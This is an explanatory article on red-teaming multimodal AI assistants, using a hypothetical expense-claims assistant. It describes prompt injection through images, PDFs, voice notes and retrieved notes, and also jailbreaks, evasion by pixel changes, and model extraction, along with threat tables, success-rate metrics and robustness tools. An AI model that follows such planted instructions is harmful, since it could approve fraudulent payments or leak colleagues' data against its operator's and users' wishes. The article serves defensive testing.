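# Testing AI systems for inference-time and cross-modal attacks, and where traditional machine-learning tests still fit

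## What is attacked and what a test measures

An inference-time attack targets a trained AI system while it processes requests. The attacker works through the system's inputs, such as a typed message, a photograph, a recording or a web page the system looks up, rather than through its training. Many current systems accept several kinds of input, or modalities, so an attack can enter in one modality and take effect in another. For example, words inside a picture can change what an assistant writes or does. Testers draw on an older body of practice for classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, and a newer one for generative systems, which write text, make images and operate other software.

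### Training, inference and the system around the model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. During training, an attacker can plant or alter training examples, or tamper with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After deployment, most attackers can only choose inputs and watch outputs.

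In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger during training and presents it later, at inference. The trigger must be rare in ordinary use to stay hidden, so a tester who does not know it is unlikely to find it by sending inputs. Passing an inference-time test is therefore weak evidence that nobody tampered with the training.

The model is also only one part of what an attacker faces. Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads photographed receipts and pays expense claims. The model turns a receipt and a question into text. Other software receives the upload, adds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), looks up the expenses policy, filters the answer and sends the money. An attack that makes the model write one odd sentence does little harm in a chat window, but it does much more if a program passes that sentence to a payment tool. A filter can also stop an attack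 that succeeds against the model alone. So if a model passes or fails a test, a product built on it may not do the same.

### How a picture becomes part of a prompt

When a claimant uploads a receipt and asks "What is the total?", software decodes the file into a grid of coloured pixels and resizes it before any neural network runs. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, pads the picture to a square and shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels, according to the model details in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). A phone photograph 4,032 pixels wide shrinks twelvefold, so letters 36 pixels tall become 3 pixels tall. *Hawkeye* (2026), a work on reading illegible writing, points out that resizing to a fixed size loses fine text. Many newer models accept variable resolutions for this reason. The model can therefore receive a very different image from the one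 a human reviewer sees on the screen.

The encoder then turns the picture into numbers. In LLaVA-1.5, it cuts the small image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each, 576 in all. Some models then merge patches to save computation. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, Google's open model, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 vectors. Each vector summarises a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

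A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that it also represents as vectors. A small network, the projector, maps the image vectors into the same space as the text vectors. In the model that *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes, the projected vectors replace an image placeholder in the prompt, and the language model processes them the same way as text tokens. Other designs keep the image vectors separate from the prompt, and the language model uses them as it writes. Finally, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far.

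Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the path from input to answer as three functions. Each input Xᵢ goes through its own encoder, Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ), which for a recording is an audio encoder. A fusion step then combines the results, Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ), and an output step produces the answer, Y = g(Z). An attacker can target any of the three.

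Nothing on this path reliably separates material the model should read from instructions it should follow. Some models put markers around a picture, but these show only where it starts and ends. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this single channel for data and instructions. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

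### The main attacks

*Evasion* changes an input so that the model gives a wrong output. In its classic form, the attacker adds a small disturbance δ to an input x, changing no pixel by more than a set amount ε, and searches for the δ that most increases the model's error. A claimant who alters a few pixels so that the assistant reads 19 dollars as 79 has carried out an evasion attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

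A *jailbreak* is a user input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. For example, an employee might get a model to help forge receipts by presenting the request as part of a role-play. Many handmade jailbreaks work because following the user's instructions conflicts with staying safe. Others use a form of input, such as a rare language or an encoding, that the model can understand but its safety training did not cover.

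*Prompt injection* places instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a supplier could print faint text on an invoice instructing the assistant to approve it. The user is often the victim of such attacks. NIST uses the term more broadly to include a user overriding the operator's instructions, which makes prompt injection harder to distinguish from jailbreaking. A test record should therefore state both who supplied the hostile text and which label the tester chose.

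*Model extraction* uses a model's answers to learn its weights or design, or to train a copy. A rival could submit thousands of receipts to a receipt-reading model and train its own model on the answers. Researchers have used queries alone to recover the internal width and one layer of weights of commercial language models, which is a real leak but only a small part of each model.

In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If the record is a bill from a rare-disease clinic, confirming this alone reveals something about the patient. Training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so in a simple version of the attack, the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold.

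*Resource exhaustion* makes a system use so much time, memory or energy that it slows down or fails for other users. A short instruction in an uploaded document can make the model do a long, pointless task before it gets to the claim.

*Side channels* leak a secret through something other than the answer, such as response time, memory use or power consumption. A claimant might time the assistant's replies to try to learn what other claimants have sent. In the laboratory, researchers have reconstructed simple neural networks from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

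### Attacks that cross modalities and attacks that combine them

*Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cross-modal attack as one that manipulates one modality to influence how the model processes another. It helps testers to use a stricter definition, in which the malicious content enters in one modality and takes effect in another. The line on the invoice fits this definition because it enters as an image and takes effect as a payment. In a 2023 experiment reviewed by Jain and colleagues, altered images led a model to call tools, such as a calendar, even though the user's text had not requested this.

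A joint-modal attack combines inputs that look harmless separately but are harmful together. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a training dataset for safer vision-language models, gives the example of a request for help with planning an event, sent with a photograph of an urban riot. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) uses test cases that split a harmful request between modalities, so that the model has to combine the parts to understand it and a filter that checks one input at a time finds nothing.

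Examining each part alone distinguishes the two. The line on the invoice is still hostile when read by itself, so a defence that extracts and screens all text in images might catch it. The same defence does not work against the riot request, because neither half is hostile by itself.

Some test sets do not reflect this difference. *VLSBench* (2024) compared models trained to refuse using text alone with models trained using both text and images. It found that text-only training was already effective on several widely used multimodal safety benchmarks, because the written questions revealed the danger. A good score on such a benchmark is evidence of text safety, but little evidence that the model can judge text and images in combination.

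Attackers can also attack several inputs at once without disguising each part as harmless. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks optimised across modalities reached jailbreak rates up to 20 times those of single-modality attacks. The 20-fold increase is a best case, and the attackers had access to the models' gradients. Still, the result shows that testing each input only separately can miss a serious weakness, even when each one passes.

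### What the attacker can see

In a white-box test, the tester has the model's weights and gradients. The gradients show which way to change each pixel slightly to raise the model's error, which makes the search for a damaging input efficient. In a black-box test, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. In a gray-box test, the tester has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. White-box tests assume a very well-informed attacker, which Vassilev and colleagues justify by saying that these tests show how a system performs in the worst case. Black-box access is closer to what most outsiders have. Even so, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

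Keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection because attacks transfer. An attacker can build an input against a model with public weights and then send it to one with secret weights. Multimodal systems make this easier because their builders reuse encoders. Gemma 3 and VectraYX-Vision-1B, for example, both use versions of SigLIP, a published image encoder. An attacker may therefore have white-box access to a product's image encoder even if its language model is closed. In a 2023 demonstration cited by Jain and colleagues, images optimised against open encoders made Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, describe them wrongly.

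The same survey tabulates 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and vulnerabilities. Of these, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, and 9 mix them. Images or video figure in 58 of the works and audio in only 9, so claims about how well multimodal systems withstand attacks are mostly based on work with images or video.

### What traditional testing covers

Traditional AI testing usually means one of four practices. The most familiar is measuring accuracy on held-out data, which are examples the developers kept out of training. Testers may also repeat the measurement with noisy inputs, such as blurred photographs or audio with static. Both give an average over inputs that no attacker chose. If the expenses assistant reads 98 of 100 held-out receipts correctly, it is unlikely to misread an honest claimant's receipt, but an attacker needs only one receipt that it misreads and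 can submit that receipt every day.

Robustness libraries close part of that gap. They search for the small change that does the most damage, so they measure something closer to the worst case. They need a correct label to compare with and a way to measure the size of the change, and both may be missing for a free-text answer or a line of print on an invoice.

The fourth practice, ordinary software security testing, checks whether a program handles malformed files, enforces permissions and relies on components with known flaws. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to established cybersecurity, but note that many AI systems are open to attacks on both the platform and the model. The expenses assistant therefore needs tests of its upload form as well as its model.

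How badly these practices fall short for multimodal systems is not well documented. IBM's *Hidden vulnerabilities in multi-modal AI* asserts that current security tools mostly suit systems with one kind of data, but offers no measurements. NIST's more careful taxonomy calls the testing of multimodal models against evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks an open challenge. It cites studies in which an attack on one modality succeeded even though the others still carried the correct information. A second input protects a model against such attacks only if developers have trained the model to use it as a safeguard.

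### The four parts of an attack test, and the number it yields

Attack-testing tools, old and new, have the same four basic parts. An attack generator produces the hostile inputs, which it may read from a fixed list, compute from gradients, or have a language model write and revise. The target, which can be a bare model or a whole product, receives these inputs. A description of the target includes its settings, because a different system prompt or a higher temperature (the setting for randomness in the output) makes it a different target. An evaluator decides whether each attempt succeeded. It can be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another model, and each of these makes mistakes. The report records the inputs, outputs, verdicts and totals.

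The usual total is the attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that were judged successful. If the evaluator gives each of n attempts a verdict J, 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

Suppose a tester tries 40 forbidden requests in 5 wordings each, and 30 of the 200 attempts succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) is then 15 per cent. A real attacker can try all five wordings and needs only one to work. The 30 successes may fall on as few as 6 requests or as many as 30, so the same ASR could mean that the attacker succeeds on anywhere from 15 to 75 per cent of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the way single verdicts are combined into a rate as part of the definition of what is measured, and they find that published studies combine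 them differently. The ASR can also change when the system has not. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls ASR a standard metric but warns that a score applies to one session and may not be reproducible.

Attack success rate (ASR) suits evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection, where each attempt either works or fails, but it is a poor fit for the other attacks. In membership inference, random guessing is right half the time when half the records are members, so a tester has to report how many members the attack finds at a given false-positive rate. For model extraction, the tester measures how closely the copy agrees with the original, and for resource exhaustion, the time, memory or energy used per request.

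## Mapping the system and deciding which attacks to test

An attack success rate describes one target and one set of attempts, so a tester first has to decide which attempts are worth making. This requires a map of the system that shows every route by which outside content reaches the model, everything the model's output can trigger, and who could attack each route.

From here on, the worked example is a hypothetical expense assistant with a few more parts than the receipt reader described so far. Employees photograph receipts in a phone app, explain them in voice notes and type questions into a chat box. Employees and suppliers can also e-mail receipts and PDF invoices to the assistant. The assistant looks up the expenses policy and its own notes on earlier claims, answers by chat or e-mail, and can approve payments of up to 200 dollars. Larger claims go to the finance team.

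### Tracing what reaches the model

Mapping works best when it starts at the model and goes backwards, because a product's screens show only the input routes its designers had in mind. The tester traces each piece of input the model receives for one answer to its source and asks who could have written it.

Vassilev and colleagues list four common design practices that allow inference-time attacks, and each suggests a place to look. Developers put standing instructions in front of the user's input. Applications fetch documents and web pages while they run. Programs use the model's output directly, for instance to build a command. In agents, a model chooses and runs tools in a loop, and the result of each action goes back to the model. Tool results are easy to miss because diagrams often show a tool as a place where data leaves. When the expense assistant searches earlier claims, it gets back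 notes that quote old receipts, so a line a supplier printed on an invoice in March can reach the model in June, while it is handling somebody else's claim.

*多模態注入* ("Multimodal injection"; Eric, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese series on securing language-model applications, divides each route into four stages: an untrusted source, a parser or encoder, the form in which the model receives the content, and a response that may trigger an action. For every route, testers then have to ask whether the content survives the conversion and what the model's output can trigger, neither of which can be determined from the file format.

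The tester then marks each conversion on the map. Resizing can erase small print. Text recognition may drop the layout of a photograph, and speech transcription may leave out a quiet second voice in a recording. PDF extraction can return body text, tables, comments, metadata and attached files, some of which a person looking at the page never sees.

Some systems process images and audio without first turning them into text. Researchers at NVIDIA describe OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both from 2025, as processing image and audio tokens directly. A product can also do both. For example, it may run text recognition on a photographed receipt to make it searchable, and also send the photograph to the model. In that case, a filter that reads only the recognised text does not check the photograph.

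For each conversion, the tester should keep the input and the output. For a transcribed voice note, Eric's list consists of a hash of the recording (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), the word-for-word transcript and the request the software sent to the model. For a PDF, the list adds the version of the extraction software and the extracted content. Without these records, nobody can tell later whether the model resisted a spoken instruction or the transcription software failed to transcribe it.

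An easy way to check the map is to put a different nonsense word in each place an outsider can write: the photograph, the file name, a PDF comment, the e-mail's subject line, and the voice note. The tester submits the claim and searches the request that reaches the model for each word. If the word from the PDF comment appears, comments are a route to the model, regardless of what is written in the design document. A text search cannot find words sent as images or audio, so the tester asks the model to read or repeat those.

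### What a fooled model could disclose or do

The next list assumes that an attack has worked. The model could then disclose anything it receives or its tools can fetch. For the expense assistant, that includes colleagues' claims, bank details and the rules that decide which claims a person checks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project's ranked list of risks, the 2026 *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (OWASP, 2026), covers this under "hidden context exposure". According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security vendor Invicti, the entry used to cover only the system prompt but now also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and developer instructions. Designers should assume that outsiders can discover all of this material.

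The assistant can also approve a payment, send an e-mail and write a note that it will read again later. Some chat windows add another action by automatically loading any image that an answer links to. If an attacker gets the model to write a colleague's bank details into the link's address, the attacker receives them when the window requests the image. Invicti notes that the 2026 list now covers this under improper output handling.

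### Describing the attacker

The description of a threat should also state the attacker's access, knowledge and patience. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish query access, which lets an attacker send inputs to the model and see its outputs, from resource control, which lets an attacker alter a document or web page that the system will read. An employee using the chat box has query access, while a supplier who sends invoices has resource control. The supplier may never see the system's replies, only whether the money arrives, and so learns much less from each failed attempt. A test that lets an automated attacker read every reply would be about right for the employee but would exaggerate what the supplier can do.

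The description of what an attacker knows should cover the defences as well as the model. For example, an employee who has had three claims sent to finance can probably work out the 200-dollar limit.

The number of attempts can change the verdict entirely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

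If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who can try 20 times has about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 tries the chance is 63 per cent, and with 250 it is 92 per cent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. The same file may fail every time, and an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the calculation predicts. Even so, a success rate of "one in a hundred" means little until the system map shows how many claims a person can submit before somebody notices.

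### Writing a success condition

Success conditions are better when testers can check them against something other than the model's own account of events, such as a payment record, a sent e-mail or a planted string in an answer. For example, testers can check "The payment system approves test claim 17, which the policy sends to finance" in the payment record. "The assistant follows the hidden instruction" is a poor condition because two people reading the same answer may disagree about whether it was met.

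Eric ran a small experiment that shows how different test conditions can answer separate questions. Each request asked Google's Gemma 4 to summarise an event poster and included a reference note with a made-up secret. There were four versions. The first used a clean poster. The second used the same clean poster but put a hostile instruction in the reference note. The third printed the instruction clearly on the poster, and the fourth printed it there in low-contrast type that a person could still read. Each version ran five times.

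Before the test, Eric chose three exact strings to look for in each answer. The public code printed on the poster would show that the model had received the image, the phrase demanded by the hostile instruction would show that the model had obeyed it, and the secret would show a leak. Eric also read every answer for signs of obedience or leaks that were worded differently. All 20 answers contained the public code, and none showed any sign of obedience or a leak.

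The public code rules out a broken upload, but the model may still not have read the faint instruction, because the code was at the top of the poster and the instruction was lower down. The typed instruction also failed, so the experiment gives no reason to think images are safer than text. Five runs are also very few. An attack that works 40 per cent of the time would fail all five about 8 per cent of the time.

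For the expense assistant, the tester would likewise record separately whether the content reached the model, whether the answer changed and whether a payment followed. If the answer changed but no payment followed, something outside the model stopped the attack, and the company should identify it before anyone removes it.

Every condition also needs a test of the same claim without the attack. Models can misread clean receipts too, so an overpayment is evidence that the attack worked only if the system pays the right amount on the clean receipt, preferably over several runs. Such mistakes may be more common than practitioners expect. Invicti reports that the practitioners who voted on the OWASP list ranked misinformation, meaning false or misleading output, near the bottom, while OWASP's incident data put it near the top.

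### The threat table

Here is the result for the expense assistant. None of the attackers has the model's weights.

| Route and conversion | Attacker | Harm | Success condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph in the app, resized, then image encoder | Employee, who sees the replies | Altered pixels make the assistant overpay | Approved amount exceeds the total on the paper receipt, and the unaltered photograph gives the right total |
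| Receipt sent by e-mail, text recognition and image encoder | Anyone who knows the address; sees at most a short reply | Printed instruction secures an approval | Payment system approves a claim that the policy sends to finance, and the same receipt without the line goes to finance |
| PDF invoice, text extraction | Supplier, who sees only whether the money arrives | Text in a comment or metadata redirects a payment | Account number in the payment request differs from the supplier's account on file |
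| Voice note, transcription | Somebody speaking or playing a recording near the employee | Background speech changes the claim | Amount or payee differs from the result for the same note without the background speech |
| Photograph and voice note together | Employee | Two parts that each look acceptable secure a payment that the policy forbids | Filters pass each part alone, and the payment system approves the pair |
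| Typed text in the chat box | Employee | Disclosure of a colleague's claims | Answer contains a string that the tester planted in another employee's record |
| Notes on earlier claims, retrieved as text | Anyone whose old receipt the notes quote | An old instruction affects a stranger's claim | Decision on an unchanged claim from a second account differs once the note is in place |
| Any upload | Employee | A claim uses so much computation that it delays others | One claim takes more than ten times the median processing time of clean claims |

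The "ten times" in the bottom row is arbitrary, and another team might choose five. The team should set the number before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that the system passes.

### What the public classifications add

A team that draws its own table will forget things, and public lists of attacks are a good way to check for gaps. These lists cannot replace the table, because their writers do not know where a particular company's receipts come from.

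The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is most useful for describing the attacker. It sorts attacks by type of AI system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to disrupt the service, make it produce what the attacker wants, extract private information and, for generative systems, enable misuse. A tester who goes through these goals one at a time can quickly notice if a table contains only payment fraud. Each attack class also has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, which arrives in outside content rather than from the user. NISTAML.015 appears under disruption, manipulation and privacy, so a reader cannot tell from the identifier alone which harm the tester had in mind.

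The taxonomy is much less helpful for distinguishing attacks by medium. Its classification for predictive systems is deliberately independent of modality, and its classification for generative systems puts typed and photographed text in the same category. It also doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk. The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025. In June 2025, NIST noted an error on one page of that edition's index of identifiers, so anyone copying identifiers from the index needs to check them against the main text.

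The OWASP list gives more weight to failures in deployed products. Prompt injection is first in the 2026 edition, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which covers models with more power to act than their task needs. Eric reports that the prompt-injection entry now covers direct input, retrieved documents, tool output, images, audio, video and memory, which are nearly all the routes in the table above. The 2025 edition already included a warning about instructions hidden in images, but the wider definition makes it harder to call a text-only test complete.

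A system like the expense assistant, which approves payments, needs to be checked against both OWASP's LLM list and its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Invicti explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that use tools, keep memory and take actions. Test records should also give the edition of the list, because the same number can refer to different risks. LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in 2025 and means misinformation in 2026.

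MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of tactics and techniques against AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It covers each stage of an attack, from gathering information about the target to the final damage, including stages that the threat table leaves out, such as how a stranger learns the receipts address or finds out what a successful claim looks like. A company still has to decide which techniques matter most to its own product. ATLAS also changes often enough that a record should include the version number. Braidwood, who runs the security vendor GLACIS, lists version 5.4, an update on agents, among the developments between December 2025 and April 2026.

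According to Invicti, an appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two from NIST, so teams don't need to label every threat by hand under OWASP, ATLAS and NIST separately. OWASP also offers FinBot, which it describes as a practice environment built around a simulated financial services application. A team can use it to rehearse on something close to an expense assistant before testing its own.

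### Ranking threats when time is short

The way OWASP made its list is a reason not to copy its order for testing. According to Invicti, the project drew on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop the attack that fewer clean cases reach a public database.

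That may well be right, but the count cannot show it, because good defences and poor reporting would produce the same low number. A company that pays a fraudulent claim because of a line on an invoice may never find out, and if it does, it has little reason to report it to a vulnerability database. A tester should therefore not drop a threat because few incidents are on record. The evidence is stronger for excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Invicti reports that both votes and incidents supported the move.

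The ranking of attacks on a product has to come from the map of that product's system. Many teams score each attack's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. But the test is largely meant to find out the likelihood, and multiplying gives a trivial daily nuisance the same score as a rare disaster. Teams can instead assume that every attack works and estimate how much damage the controls outside the model would fail to prevent.

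Suppose the mailbox accepts 20 claims a day from unknown senders. With a 200-dollar limit on each, a stranger could take 4,000 dollars a day. An employee limited to five claims a day could take 1,000, and the company would know who submitted them. A redirected supplier payment could be far larger, but the attack fails if finance confirms every new account number by telephone, so that check is the first thing to test. With that check in place, the e-mail route ranks highest. The team has to use judgement to rank harms that can't sensibly be given a dollar value, such as showing one employee another's medical receipts.

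Threats that share a route can often share test files, which saves time. Even the lowest-ranked routes should get one or two attempts, because a surprising result there may mean the map is wrong. The team should also list the threats it left out, with the reason for each.

### When the map misses a route

Suppose the company skips all this and tests the assistant only in the chat box, where its staff use it. Testers type 500 hostile requests, none produces an improper payment, and the assistant goes live with an attack success rate of zero.

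Most claims, however, arrive by e-mail. A separate program opens each message, runs text recognition on the attachment and pastes the result into the prompt under the heading "claim details". The filter that blocked many of the typed requests is in the chat software, so it never checks e-mailed text. The mail program also runs under a service account with payment rights, whereas the testers used ordinary staff accounts. The test therefore did not reproduce the filtering, text conversion or permissions that would apply to an instruction printed in a supplier's attachment.

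Counting a week's claims by route and comparing the counts with the test cases would have exposed the problem, because most claims arrived by e-mail and no test covered that route. Testing more typed requests would not have revealed this gap.

A tester may make the same mistake with the right files by sending hostile receipts straight to the model's image input when the product gives the model only recognised text. Eric warns against confusing these two paths, because extracting text from a picture is different from processing the picture with a vision model. The tester has to send the hostile receipts by e-mail, as a supplier would.

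## What older robustness tools measure and where their assumptions fail

In one row of the expense assistant's threat table, an employee alters a few pixels of a receipt and the assistant overpays. Testers had software for this kind of attack long before chatbots became popular, but it is less clear how far that software helps with the rest of the table. IBM's *Hidden vulnerabilities in multi-modal AI* claims that current security tools mostly suit systems with one kind of data. In *Stress-testing multimodal AI applications is a new frontier for red teams*, Owen-Jackson quotes Ruben Boonen, an IBM security specialist, on how one kind of tool works. The tester has an image classifier score a picture and keeps changing the picture, for instance by adding noise, until the classifier mislabels it. Neither article reports what happens when testers use such a tool on a multimodal system.

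Researchers have since done this, and their results support about half of IBM's claim. Free-form answers and the software around a model violate most of the older tools' assumptions, but image input violates far fewer. In one 2023 comparison, the older methods worked far better through images than through text.

### What a robustness library does

A robustness library puts a model behind a standard interface so the same attack code can run against many models. The tester supplies the model, a set of examples with correct labels and a limit on how much the attack may change each example. The library returns the altered examples and the model's robust accuracy, the share of those examples the model still gets right. Most attacks follow gradients when they have white-box access. With black-box access, they estimate the gradients from many queries or, as Boonen describes, try changes and keep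 the ones that help.

IBM Research created the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). According to Cankurt (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, it has more than 55 evasion, poisoning, model extraction and privacy attacks, including membership inference, and handles images, tables, audio and video. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains that support for tables was meant for businesses, which often store data this way. The expense company could therefore use ART on its speech recogniser, or on a fraud model that scores claims from a table. But testing each kind of data separately is different from testing a system that combines a photograph with a voice note.

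Cankurt dates the latest version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), 1.20.1, to July 2025, and Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed it as the newest in June 2026. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, the previous version added support for newer YOLO models, which find and label objects in a picture, and introduced a measure named GREAT Score. GREAT Score uses generative models to estimate a classifier's robustness, but does not test the generative models themselves. Version 1.20.0 also dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, two older machine-learning frameworks, although IBM Research's ART page still lists both.

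ART can also put the tester at risk. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs. In ART versions up to 1.20.1, the component loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code. A team that tests other people's models should load them on an isolated machine.

Foolbox is narrower and concentrates on evasion. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, 2020) presents a version that works directly with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. PyUp dates the latest release, 3.3.4, to March 2024. According to PyPI, the main index of Python packages, the developers test it with PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, which are several years old. Using it on a current vision-language model will probably require some repair work first.

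CleverHans is another early library of attacks on classifiers, and Microsoft's Counterfit is a tool for security assessments of machine-learning models. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, so testers can't mislead themselves by choosing poor settings. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts that AutoAttack's developers ran it on more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Before using any of these three tools, a tester should check the date of its last release and which framework versions it supports, because an attack that doesn't run properly can make a vulnerable model look robust.

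### Searching for the most damaging small change

In symbols, the search for the most damaging change δ to an input x uses the model f, the correct label y and a loss L, which measures how wrong the model's answer is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. If ε is 8/255, no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other measures add up the sizes of all the changes, take the straight-line distance, or count how many numbers changed.

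Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search. It starts at or near the original input and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y))).

The attack moves every number in the input by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss, according to the gradient ∇L. The projection Π then pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range of valid colours.

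Suppose a model with three inputs approves a claim when its score is above zero. The weights on the inputs are 2, −1 and 3, and an ordinary claim scores 1.0. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 lowers the score by decreasing the first and third inputs, which have positive weights, and increasing the second, which has a negative weight. The score falls by 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2, from 1.0 to −0.2, so the model no longer approves the claim.

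A noise test, by contrast, moves each input by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2. Only about one such change in 288 flips the decision, because all three inputs have to move almost as far as they can in the right directions. Fifty noisy copies of the claim would probably all get the same decision as the original. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers to move. Each may have a tiny effect, but an attack makes the effects add up, whereas in random noise they mostly cancel out.

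*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide that many researchers follow, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A test with a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. The guide defines robustness as the worst loss within the limit on input changes, averaged over examples, which usually can't be computed exactly for a real network. A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and may still miss the worst input. A successful attack therefore proves that a damaging change exists, but a failed attack does not prove that there is none.

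The result also depends on the limit ε. In the worked example, the smallest limit that flips the decision is 1/6, or about 0.17, so an attack with a limit of 0.15 always fails and one with a limit of 0.2 always succeeds. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues therefore recommend measuring robust accuracy over a range of limits instead of at one. They also distinguish attacks that do the most damage within a fixed limit from attacks that look for the smallest change that flips the decision. Success rates from the first kind are not directly comparable with median change sizes from the second.

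### A correct answer and a limit on the change

This method assumes a fixed correct answer, a loss with usable gradients, a meaningful limit on changes to the input, one input, one query and a model that stays the same. In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these assumptions failed when the field moved from classifiers to large language models. They argue that the field now works on problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, though it had not solved the easier ones.

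The altered receipt still has a correct answer. If the paper receipt shows 19 dollars, then 79 is wrong. A jailbreak test can't be scored this way, because there is no formal definition of a harmful response. Rando and colleagues describe how researchers first searched responses for certain phrases and later asked another language model to judge them. They object that this is circular, because a defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still let through everything the judge misses.

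Success is easier to judge for prompt injection, and Rando and colleagues accept that its goal is often clear. The tester can check whether an e-mail went out or whether the payment system approved test claim 17. Even with free-form output, the tester can often establish a correct answer by asking a narrow question or by checking an action instead of the wording. Checking an action provides no gradient, however, because a payment record does not show which pixels to change.

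The limit on the change, ε, is meant to preserve the correct answer. As the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues explains, researchers assume that a small enough change leaves the true label as it was. If an employee repaints the 1 on a 19-dollar receipt as a clear 7, the receipt now shows 79 dollars and the model reads it correctly. Improving how the model reads won't stop this kind of forgery. With a small ε, a person still sees 19, so the model is wrong if it reads a different number.

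The limit ε on the size of a change doesn't serve this purpose for jailbreaks. The operator never wants the harmful answer, whatever the user typed, so the attack doesn't have to resemble an original input. Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost always let the attacker send any input. A supplier who prints an instruction on an invoice also makes a change far larger than any usual ε, and is free to do so. The attack may even work better if the text looks like an ordinary part of the invoice.

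A test that allows only small changes therefore gives one-sided evidence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider it almost certain that a model which fails under small changes will also fail under more realistic attacks, but passing does not imply that it will withstand them. It matters to the company if the assistant misreads receipts after invisible changes, but even if it reads them all correctly, the company still doesn't know how it responds to printed instructions.

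### Why image attacks succeeded where text attacks failed

PGD needs to change the input in small steps. This works for images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter, but text is made of discrete words. A gradient step may land between two words, and rounding to the nearest real word can undo the improvement.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which select up to 30 tokens to insert into a conversation to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training, the highest success rate in any setting was 8 per cent. This could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak.

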